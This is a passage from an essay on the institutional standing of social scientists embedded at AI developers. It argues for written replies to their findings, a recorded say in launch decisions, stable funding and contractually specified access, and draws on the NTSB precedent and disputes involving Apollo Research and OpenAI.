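A named decision-maker should have to answer an embedded social scientist's findings in writing within a fixed time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if it has little influence on decisions, and a duty to reply at least makes the work harder to ignore. The closest evidence comes from transport. The US Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board. The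 board can't compel anyone to follow its advice, yet recipients have acted on more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Its public standing and the crashes it investigates probably explain much of that. There is no comparable record from an AI developer.

Most companies wouldn't give her a veto over launches, but she could ask for a defined say in the decision. For example, before the A/B test begins, she could send a written objection to whoever approves the release, and that person would have to record a reason for overruling it. OpenAI's launch of the April 2025 update and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra only weakly support this approach, because the different outcomes may have been due to better evidence rather than better procedure. No public case shows a social scientist using such a right.

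The case for stable funding rests mostly on what happened to teams that lacked it, such as Suchman's at Xerox and Mission Alignment at OpenAI. A social scientist could ask for a budget that lasts as long as her study, and for severance pay that doesn't depend on her silence. No one has shown that secure funding gives researchers more influence, and the STIR visitors changed laboratory practices in twelve weeks on temporary grants. But a study that follows users for two years needs funding that would survive a reorganisation in the first year.

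Outside funding doesn't guarantee access either. Donors pay for METR, but it can work at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic agrees. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI suggests that an embedded social scientist's contract should list the datasets, meetings and people she needs, and specify who settles any later disagreement about what the list means.
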